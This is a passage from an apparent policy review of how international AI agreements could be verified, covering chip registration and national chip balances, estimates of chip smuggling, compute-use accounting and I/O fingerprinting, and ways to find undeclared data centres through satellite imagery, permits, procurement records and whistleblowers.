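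If members discovered a violation, they would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the political will for any of this. They propose building up to the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

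### Registering chips from factory to data centre

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors published AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario and set of recommendations that would allow AI development to continue slowly and in public. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay it until 2040. They require companies to make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and lets governments see what those companies are doing. Larsen and his co-authors call the scenario primarily a recommendation and do not expect events to follow it.

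Its chip rules, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes them, cover the hardware from manufacture to use. Factories that make AI chips and companies that buy them would register with their government and submit to inspections, and the buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register, and inspectors would check that they were very secure against cyber-attack. A data centre that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of its training runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

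The aim is for each country to know where all the chips are without relying on the other's word. Suppose a factory records the sale of 50,000 chips to a company whose data centres hold only 45,000. Inspectors would have a reason to ask about the other 5,000 even if every declared training run looked lawful. This comparison could miss chips that a factory made secretly or that were already in stock before registration began. The paper discusses covert projects separately.

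Eventually, the chips would run cryptographic software that would let either the United States or China halt their work at any time. This would be a much faster response to a violation than sanctions, but it would work only on chips that had the software. Each government would also have to accept that its rival could switch off its data centres, which seems a harder concession than letting inspectors count machines.

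### The surveillance objection

Several people objected that Plan A's chip rules would create a "global panopticon" or an "Orwellian dystopia". They worried about government power as well as paperwork, since officials required to find every AI chip may claim wide powers to search for them.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replies on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the United States already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall similarly. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record sales in a database. These rules annoy doctors and patients, and sometimes contribute to missed prescriptions and shortages, but they have not turned the country into a police state. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and larger companies own those factories. Alexander, who co-wrote an earlier scenario with some of the people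 who wrote Plan A, guesses that regulating chips might raise their prices by a few per cent, though he says he does not know.

Under Plan A, ordinary people would not need a licence for a laptop or phone. A single H100 costs about $40,000, and consumer chips are poor substitutes, partly because sending data between them takes too long. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double from its current level, Plan A would consider limiting total output or redesigning the chips to make them useless for training AI.

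This answer works well for registration, since a rule that covers chip factories and large data centres need not affect most households. It is less informative about how officials would look for unregistered chips. MIRI's draft includes intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers, and its restrictions on AI research could affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards.

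They also argue that an uncontrolled race is more dangerous to freedom, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This part of the privacy case for the agreement depends on a disputed forecast, and it will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off or would not concentrate power in this way.

The burden could also spread as technology improves. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a rule that now covers groups of more than 16 chips would have to cover groups of about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to give the same assurance. Eventually, the rule would reach consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable to monitor. They propose restrictions on research partly to prevent this,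 but those restrictions would also be intrusive.

### Borrowing individual tools from the IAEA

A government could adopt only parts of these schemes. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, covering both model development and compute. She rates each tool on how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it and how soon they could. She takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

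She discusses three tools in detail. One is an AI version of the IAEA's open-source database, which receives a high feasibility rating. Twice a day, the IAEA's system automatically collects news, scientific papers, government documents and social media posts and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the entries. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

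Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. The IAEA invites states to share trade data and other information beyond what their agreements require, or to report more often. AI companies could similarly publish incident reports, results from attempts to make their models misbehave, and details of third-party audits. Many already publish some information about new models, but they could stop or leave out anything embarrassing. Krawec gives a low rating to hardware inventory reports, her counterpart to the itemised lists of nuclear material that states submit, because these reports would require a central body with the power to demand them.

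The ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce a tool, so a highly rated one might still detect very little. A careful government would keep a secret training run out of the news and scientific journals, so the open-source database would probably miss it. Still, the database would not depend on a government's own list of sites, and a report of an unexplained chip shipment could help a verifier decide where to look. An inventory report would cover only declared data centres. Krawec therefore recommends overlapping sources, so that analysts can compare public information with companies' disclosures and inspection results.

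### What existing laws and agreements cover

The EU has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the provider's model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

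With these powers, the AI Office could discover that a company had understated the compute used to train a model it sold in Europe. An independent scientific panel can also alert the office to a model that may pose systemic risks. But the rules mainly apply to models that companies place on the EU market, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that a developer trained and kept secret would be much harder for the office to investigate. The office is also not responsible for searching Europe for unknown clusters of chips.

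US states have moved ahead of Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits. An outside auditor with access to internal records is more likely to find an undisclosed training run than an official who reads only what the company publishes. But the auditor can examine only developers that the law covers, and neither state has authority over the federal government's AI projects.

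The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. An auditor might discover an undeclared run at one of the six companies, but the accord creates no check on anyone else in the country.

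The dialogue between the U.S. and Chinese governments does not include audits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the two sides to meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the two governments describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits alongside the incident channel.

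On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The reported terms of the Shenzhen summit added no inspections. Even a working incident channel would reveal an undeclared training run only if the government responsible chose to report it.

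The table compares the proposals and existing measures on the assumption that each works as intended.

| Scheme and status | Who checks what | Consequence of a bad result | Could it reveal an undeclared run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (proposal, 2023) | International auditors examine national regulators of civilian AI | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Only indirectly, unless it also tracks hardware |
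| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement (proposal, 2024) | The agency certifies national regimes; auditors check data centres and chips | Loss of advanced chip imports | Yes at declared data centres; elsewhere only through missing registered chips |
| MIRI draft agreement (proposal, 2025) | US and Chinese inspectors check chips, data centres and training runs | Sanctions, then possible disruption of the project | Yes, but small sites are difficult if the government obstructs the search |
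| Plan A (proposal, 2026) | Inspectors check chip factories, buyers and data centres | The United States or China could eventually halt the chips | Yes, if chip records show a gap or inspectors check the right data centre |
| Open-source database for AI (proposal, 2026) | Researchers collect and compare public information | None of its own | It could provide a lead |
| EU AI Act (powers in force since August 2026) | The AI Office examines general-purpose models and their providers | Orders to correct or withdraw a model, and fines | Possibly at a known provider; it has no duty to search for hidden sites |
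| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | Large developers report to the state | Civil penalties | Unlikely without a report or a whistleblower |
| Illinois SB 315 (state law) | Independent auditors examine developers | Depends on enforcement by the state | Possibly at a developer that the law covers |
| White House accord (voluntary, September 2026) | External auditors examine six companies | No legal penalty | Possibly at those companies |
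| US–China dialogue (agreed September 2026) | The governments exchange information, with no audits | None | Only if a government discloses it |

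## Accounting for a country's chips and their use

Most of the stricter schemes require someone to know how many AI chips a country has and what it does with them. Chip accounting means checking the chips a country has acquired against those it can show. Use accounting means showing what the declared chips did, with no large block of work unexplained. A verifier needs both, because a country could cheat with its declared chips or with hidden ones.

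### The national balance

The verifier first works out how many chips the country ought to have:

*Expected stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements*

Inspectors compare the number of chips a country should have, according to its records, with the number they can count. Suppose a country began the year with 600,000 AI chips, imported 400,000, made 50,000, exported 30,000 and scrapped 20,000. It should have 1,000,000. If inspectors find 980,000, the gap is 20,000. Someone may have hidden those chips or sold them abroad, but they may also be in crates at a port, or a clerk may have entered an order twice. A count above 1,000,000 would also need explaining, because it would mean the country had a source of chips missing from the records.

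Nobody collects these figures for arms control, so a verifier would have to assemble them from other sources. Chipmakers' sales are the best starting point, because so few companies sell AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates Nvidia's shipments by dividing the company's revenue from AI chips by their average prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips.

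Even a perfect sales record would identify only the buyer, who may install the chips in another country. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and they run data centres on several continents.

Customs records cover chips when they cross a border, but World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out that the standard product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. Researchers can still get rough national shares from these records. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses them to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. One percentage point of the January 2026 world total is at least 150,000 H100-equivalents, so shares like these could not reveal that 10,000 chips were missing.

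A verifier could compare a country's exports with the importing countries' records. Chip retirements are harder to check. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years, but an owner can write off a chip that still works, so the verifier would want proof that it had been destroyed or resold.

### Hardware inventory reports

States or companies would supply the counted side of the balance by submitting hardware inventory reports, one of the tools in Krawec's mapping. A report might, for example, give the model and serial number of every chip at a site, when it arrived, who supplied it and whether it is running, in storage or away for repair. It would also list every chip that had left since the previous report. A verifier could use the serial numbers to check each chip against the maker's sales records.

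A national register could hold the same information. Baker and colleagues consider a register of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. They also think owners would reveal less by declaring their chips than by declaring what they use them for. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

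Someone would still have to check that the listed chips exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes three ways to check a chip's location that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Inspectors can visit, though the paper proposes this only for high-risk exports. Auditors can direct a video tour remotely, but someone could stage the tour or generate the video with AI. Trusted servers in known places can measure how long a chip takes to reply, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them. This last method is little help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

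Chips in transit matter because the stock grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent month's deliveries make up about 7% of all the capacity ever sold. If imports were recorded a month before inspectors could count them, an honest country would appear to be missing about 7% of its compute. The same growth also helps the verifier, because about 60% of all capacity would be less than a year old, so poor records from the early years would matter less with time.

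### How big a gap would count as evidence

Outsiders can test public estimates of chip sales when a company discloses its own figures. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few. For the older Hopper generation it gave 4.3 million, against a disclosed 4 million. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much less accurate, at 2.5 million chips before Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Both are American companies that report to investors every quarter, so estimates for a secretive state would probably be less accurate.

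To see how much such errors matter, suppose a verifier estimates that a country has acquired 1,000,000 chips, net of exports and retirements, with a standard error of 50,000, meaning the estimate would fall within 50,000 of the truth about two times in three. Inspectors count the declared chips perfectly. The verifier wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when the country is honest, so it raises an alarm only if its estimate exceeds the inspectors' count by at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 82,000 chips.

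If the country hides 10,000 chips, the verifier will raise an alarm only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than for an honest country. The country would have to hide about 82,000 chips for the verifier to have a 50% chance of noticing, and about 164,000 for a 95% chance. By the earlier calculation, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days.

The table shows how the chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips changes with the quality of the records.

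| Standard error | Gap that triggers the alarm | Chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 150,000 (15%) | 247,000 | 6% |
| 50,000 (5%) | 82,000 | 7% |
| 20,000 (2%) | 33,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 16,000 | 26% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 8,000 | 64% |
| 3,000 (0.3%) | 5,000 | 95% |

Cutting the error from 15% to 5% would take a great deal of work and barely help the verifier find 10,000 chips. The large improvement comes when the error falls below 1%. That requires transaction records, because no estimate from revenue and average prices is nearly that accurate.

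The verifier should first improve the records with the largest errors. If the total error of 50,000 came from an error of 40,000 in imports and an unrelated error of 30,000 in domestic production, halving the production error would reduce the total only to about 43,000, while halving the import error would reduce it to about 36,000. This assumes the errors are independent. If the verifier used the same wrong price for every quarter, all its estimates would be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more quarters would not help.

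With serial numbers, a verifier that found a gap of 10,000 chips could ask the owner to produce those particular chips, rather than having to decide whether the gap was larger than chance would explain. Clerical mistakes would remain, but the owner could usually clear them up. The verifier would still miss unregistered chips, as it would under Belfield's scheme.

### Smuggled chips

Comparing one country's chip records with inspectors' counts cannot reveal chips that were smuggled in and hidden, because those chips are missing from both. The shortfall appears in the country the chips left. A verifier would therefore have to start from chipmakers' total output and balance many countries' records together.

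The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how one company's records can reveal a shortfall of chips that national estimates would hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites. The shortfall of about 50,000 is too large to blame on ordinary bookkeeping. The records did not show where the chips had gone, and Epoch AI's range for the number diverted to China in this case starts at zero.

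A physical count can also be wrong. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to get through audits. An inspector who only counted boxes would have missed this, but it would have been much harder to fool one who verified each chip's identity electronically.

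Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers started from indictments and press investigations that together alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000. They adjusted for false reports and failed deliveries, then scaled the figure up by assuming that only about a quarter of diversion had been uncovered. They based that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000.

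They also made an estimate from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each was likely to handle, and got about 700,000. The agreement between the two estimates is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. For 2024 alone, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of around 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method and estimated 169,000.

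On the median estimate, smuggled chips would be roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The 5% error in the hypothetical case would then be 100,000 H100-equivalents. The range for smuggling alone spans 1.3 million, so an outside verifier trying to account for China's chips today would have a far larger error than in the hypothetical case.

Better evidence may narrow the range. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. It concludes that China still obtains restricted chips through illicit channels, opaque vendors and gaps in the export rules. But investigators can find contracts and sellers partly because selling these chips is legal inside China. If China signed an agreement and wanted to hide chips from inspectors, it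 would have good reason to shut that market or conceal it.

### Domestic production and unequal chips

A country that makes its own chips controls more of the evidence. Epoch AI cites analysts' estimates that Huawei produced about 700,000 or 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents. That range corresponds to a standard error of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents for this one manufacturer.

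Forecasts of chip production in 2026 still span a wide range. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Companies' published accounts can give more precise figures. The Chinese company Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI used Cambricon's revenue figures to estimate that about 110,000 of them were data-centre chips and the rest were small chips for other devices. However, a government that wanted to conceal production could tell the company to stop publishing its accounts.

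Components provide a partial check on estimates of chip production. Every advanced chip needs silicon and packaging, and usually specialised memory. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the amounts of these components implied by chip sales with estimates of their supply. If a country imported its memory, a verifier could use those imports to limit its estimate of how many chips the country had made. This would work less well if the country also made memory itself.

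Even an exact chip count can misrepresent a country's computing capacity, because chips differ widely in performance. Epoch AI counts Cambricon's main chip as about a quarter of an H100. The figures in its smuggling report imply that Nvidia's older A100 is equivalent to about a third of an H100, and the newer B200 to about 2.5 H100s. If a company secretly replaced 10,000 B200s with 10,000 A100s, its chip count would stay the same, but inspectors would lose track of about 22,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would therefore need to record every chip's model.

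Converting all chips into H100 equivalents loses information too. The usual conversion compares arithmetic speed, but running a finished model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. It would be safer to keep a separate balance for each chip model and convert to a common unit only to compare the total with a threshold.

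### What the declared chips did

Once the verifier has a list of chips, it needs to know how they are used. Baker and colleagues would require organisations that own or use large clusters, meaning thousands of chips working for months, to declare both the clusters and their use. A usage declaration would include the training code, the data, the finished model and information about how busy the hardware was. Because this material includes an AI company's most valuable secrets, the operator would submit it through secure systems that let the verifier run agreed tests without reading it.

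The verifier would check that the operator did the declared work, for example by repeating samples of it on chips that both sides had secured. It would then add up the declared work and compare the total with what the cluster could have done, using power meters and other sensors. The total would also have to include lawful work unrelated to AI, such as weather forecasting.

For example, 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days over 90 days. If the operator can explain 1.7 million, the remaining 100,000 might be repairs and idle time, but they are also about a third of the 290,000 chip-days needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Unexplained work on known chips could be combined with work on hidden chips to break a limit, so Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as checking for anything above half that limit.

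An operator could also hide work by pretending to be inefficient. Suppose its 20,000 chips can sustain 40% of their peak speed on a declared training run, but it tells the verifier they sustain only 30%. It could finish the declared run on time with 15,000 chips and use the other 5,000 for something else. Those 5,000 would pass 10^25 FLOP in 58 days. The verifier needs to know how efficiently a given cluster should run a given job, and Baker and colleagues list working this out as an unsolved research problem.

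### Recording what goes in and out

Power meters can show that chips were busy but reveal little about what they computed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside would compute a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes and can't practically be used to recover the data.

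The verifier would keep the hashes and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes and ask for the matching data. The operator would send it to a secure facility, where separate equipment would replay the declared work and check that the results matched. The operator could not invent a harmless history afterwards, because the invented data would not match the hashes.

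The device also has to stop hidden messages. An operator might encode the results of a secret job in the timing of network packets or in unused header fields, so the device would retime the packets and overwrite those fields with random numbers. The two sides would generate the numbers together so that neither could use them to send a message. The operator could inspect everything sent to the verifier to confirm that it contained only hashes. The design therefore doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

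For use accounting, the method mainly helps by making it harder to get the products of secret work out of the building. It does not directly prevent the work, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. It also requires physical monitoring, since a technician with a storage drive could bypass the cables. The operator must store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires. Exact replay remains difficult because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time it runs. The design does not cover undeclared chips.

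*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, combines similar network taps with replay on several different trusted machines, memory wiping and resource accounting. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft paper on the same kind of system, also does not cover data centres the verifier doesn't know about, though it calls them a "very important, upstream problem". Neither system could make up for poor accounting of a country's chips.

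### Compute allocation disclosures

A simpler disclosure would sort a company's computing into a few categories. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sets out a proposal for this from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. AI companies would regularly report how much of their compute went to AI research and development, safety research, serving customers and other uses. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support.

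The proposal is meant to let companies slow AI development and prove that they have. One possible rule would cap AI research at 10% of a company's compute. Lifland prefers such caps to delays on training runs alone, because researchers would keep improving their methods during a delay. Those improvements could produce a sudden jump once training resumed, or another country could steal them. He argues that auditors would need the disclosures even for rules that don't mention compute. For instance, if a company had to wait before using a new model internally, auditors would have to check that none of its chips was running that model.

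Auditors would have to confirm that the company used its declared chips as it claimed and that it had no others. Suppose a company declares 500,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them for research, exactly meeting a 10% cap. If it also uses 50,000 undeclared chips for research, it has doubled its research compute and raised the true share to about 18%, but every figure in its disclosure would still look right.

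The categories would also cause arguments. A company might call an experiment safety research when it also makes the next model more capable. Researchers could do AI research with a model that officially serves customers, and Lifland says that auditors would have to rule this out. Auditors would therefore need detailed definitions and access to the work itself, which would make the scheme more intrusive than reporting percentages alone.

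Adding up the disclosures of all the leading companies would give a government a useful picture of their declared computing, but would not cover organisations that had not joined. Outsiders could roughly compare the disclosures with the estimates described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which cover how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference. But those estimates come from public evidence and could not replace an audit.

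### What verifiers could use now

Verifiers could begin with cloud companies' billing records, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates as usable today because the companies already log how many chips each customer uses and for how long. The records do not cover chips that a company runs for itself, and if a customer splits a job among several providers, none of them can see the whole job. The same study rates facility power meters as ready for coarse checks, but found no published false-alarm rate for them. Software that recognises AI training from such signals has reached 95% accuracy with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it on people trying to disguise their work.

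Staffing is also a constraint. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the US agency that enforces export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and there is no system for accrediting outside auditors to help it.

The more precise tools are at an earlier stage. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot of network taps and repeated computation for one rack of Nvidia H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Cankaya and colleagues want their design to work for data centres with around 100,000 chips. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, which would not include the secure replay facility or the physical monitoring.

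Meters built into the chips are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both built-in and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

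## Looking for undeclared data centres and training

A gap in the chip balance suggests that chips are missing but doesn't show where they went, and 10,000 hidden chips may leave no noticeable gap. A verifier therefore also has to look for undeclared data centres and training runs. Harack lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims as a general difficulty of verifying AI agreements. Photographs can't prove that there is no secret data centre, even though a single good one could prove that there is.

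### How small a site matters

A signal is only useful if it can reveal sites small enough to matter. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power and computing capacity, the computing equipment in four of the largest AI data centres draws between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The table applies that range to smaller sites, with the same assumptions about chip speed as before. Cooling and other overheads would add 20–50% to the power, and older chips would generally need more power for the same computing capacity.

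| H100-equivalents | Power for the computing equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,200 | 3–4 MW | 3 months |
| 10,000 | 8–13 MW | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 40–65 MW | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 80–130 MW | 3 days |

A search that reliably found every site above 50 MW would still miss sites that could pass the EU's threshold within a month.

### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how much an analyst can learn from commercial and free satellite photographs. It focuses on sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller data centres may be inside buildings with no distinctive features.

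In an image with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, an analyst can identify most of the equipment outside a large data centre. The main hall usually has a big, flat, pale roof, as many warehouses do, so the analyst looks for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and cooling towers with large circular fans. A similar building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. These clues vary by country. In the hot climate of the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

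The study compares dated images of a 100 MW data centre under construction in the emirate of Ajman with announcements from its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025 was also unrealistic.

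The earliest Ajman image, from May 2024, is more relevant to a search. Five months before Khazna announced the project, the site contained two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst could see construction but could not tell that the site would become a data centre.

The study tested whether an analyst could identify equipment and estimate power at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, which has about 200,000 AI chips. One of the three substations looked about the same size as a neighbouring one rated at 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it could supply a similar amount, which broadly matched the local utility's plans. Epoch AI's method, which estimates power from the cooling equipment, gave roughly 200–500 MW for the whole site, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

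In both cases the analyst already knew where the data centre was. The Federation of American Scientists considers this kind of imagery poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Its study did not measure how often an analyst would find an unknown data centre or mistake a warehouse for one. Software that could search a whole country automatically is still mostly an idea. It would need many training images and a reliable way to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

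### Epoch AI's map

Jacobs's *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom* describes how Epoch AI's researchers find data centres by combining building permits, land-use maps and satellite photographs. At each site, they identify the type of cooling, count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From this they estimate the site's power and computing capacity.

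When Epoch AI launched the map in November 2025, it covered 13 of the largest American sites. They held about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, or some 2.5 million H100-equivalents, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. By late 2026 the map covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Most were in the United States, where permits are often public.

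The map includes some sites below 50 MW, so its method can find smaller data centres than the Federation's study examined. The map's coverage of sites that small is unknown. Epoch AI says some facilities are so obscure that they don't appear in news reports, rumours or existing databases, and these would be hard to add to any map built from public information.

PurePC reports that Epoch AI is 80% confident that a site's true power is between 66% and 150% of its published estimate, so an estimate of 300 MW would mean a range of about 200–450 MW. The range is wide partly because satellites can show the size of a fan but not its speed, which can change the estimate of cooling capacity by up to a factor of two. This range applies only to sites Epoch AI has found and doesn't indicate how many its map has missed.

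### Electricity, heat and permits

Electricity supply could also help the verifier find a site. A data centre drawing 50 MW uses about as much power as a small city, and a grid operator would have to plan for it. A site with 3,200 chips needs only a few megawatts, as many factories do. The grid operator's records would show the load but not what caused it, and a government hiding the site might also control the records. A site that generates its own power may not appear in them. Plan A's covert-project analysis includes a Chinese programme hidden under a hydroelectric dam.

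Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, which has to leave the building. A study by the Federation of American Scientists suggests looking for this heat with thermal satellites. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. According to the study, it could probably show heat from roofs, chillers and substations. The study left testing this to future research, so it gives no minimum size for a detectable site. Steelworks and chemical plants would also be hot, so an analyst would need other evidence to distinguish them from a data centre.

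Building and environmental permits can reveal a data centre before it opens, or show that its owner has built more than it declared. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aircraft in April 2025 showed 35. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs exposed a violation because people could compare them with the permit, but a secret site would have no permit to check.

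Even public permits can be easy to miss. Jacobs reports that xAI installed gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site near Memphis across the state border in Mississippi, so a search of only Tennessee's records would have missed them. Other developers build under the names of shell companies. A government could also exempt a secret military site from publishing permits.

Construction gives the verifier some time to find a new data centre. The Federation says data centres usually take 18–30 months from concept to opening, although xAI aimed to have Colossus 2 fully operating within 12. But installing a few thousand chips in an existing building might need little visible construction.

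### Purchases, trade and rented chips

Procurement records can reveal a project too small for satellite analysts to notice. In a limited search of three Chinese online marketplaces, CNAS found 132 listings for AI chips that the United States restricts. The server listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips each. Three sellers with that much stock would have enough chips for the 3,200-chip run in the table. But a seller may not have the chips it advertises, and a listing doesn't show who bought them or where they went.

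Trade records have similar gaps. Chinese sellers told reporters they worked through foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys, so customs officials might see nothing unusual in the paperwork. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, indictments and press investigations have uncovered less than half of the smuggling into China, even if every allegation is correct. However, the estimate rests partly on an assumed detection rate.

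Better customer records would help investigators find undeclared data centres. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Trump administration introduced rules for selling certain chips to China that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities as a bank would. Chipmakers must also prove that their customers check their own customers in the same way. Investigators could use these records to trace chips past the first buyer, provided the people supplying the records told the truth.

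For training on rented chips, the cloud provider's records matter more than photographs of the building. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that they could analyse a data centre perfectly and still not know who was using it. The provider would know which account had rented 3,200 chips for three months, though it might not know who was behind the account or what the chips had computed. A developer can also split the work across several sites or accounts. To detect this, the verifier would need to identify the real customer behind each account and add up that customer's use over time and across providers.

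### Insiders and intelligence services

People who work on a secret project could report it even if nothing about the building looked suspicious. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection as a verification method because it would let employees credibly confirm or contradict their employers' claims. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the risk of a leak grows with a project's importance and the number of people who know about it.

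Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 39%. With 300, it is 95%. In reality, they may all fear the same punishment. If the government threatened their families, 300 people might be no more likely to speak than 50. A whistleblower may also be mistaken or lying, so the verifier would need a way to check the report without exposing its source.

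Intelligence services can combine informants, intercepted messages and better satellites than the public can use. MIRI estimates that they could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 8–13 MW in the table above. That is well below the size the Federation's study concentrates on. MIRI's estimate is a judgement about what the agencies could do, and there is no public record of how often they succeed.

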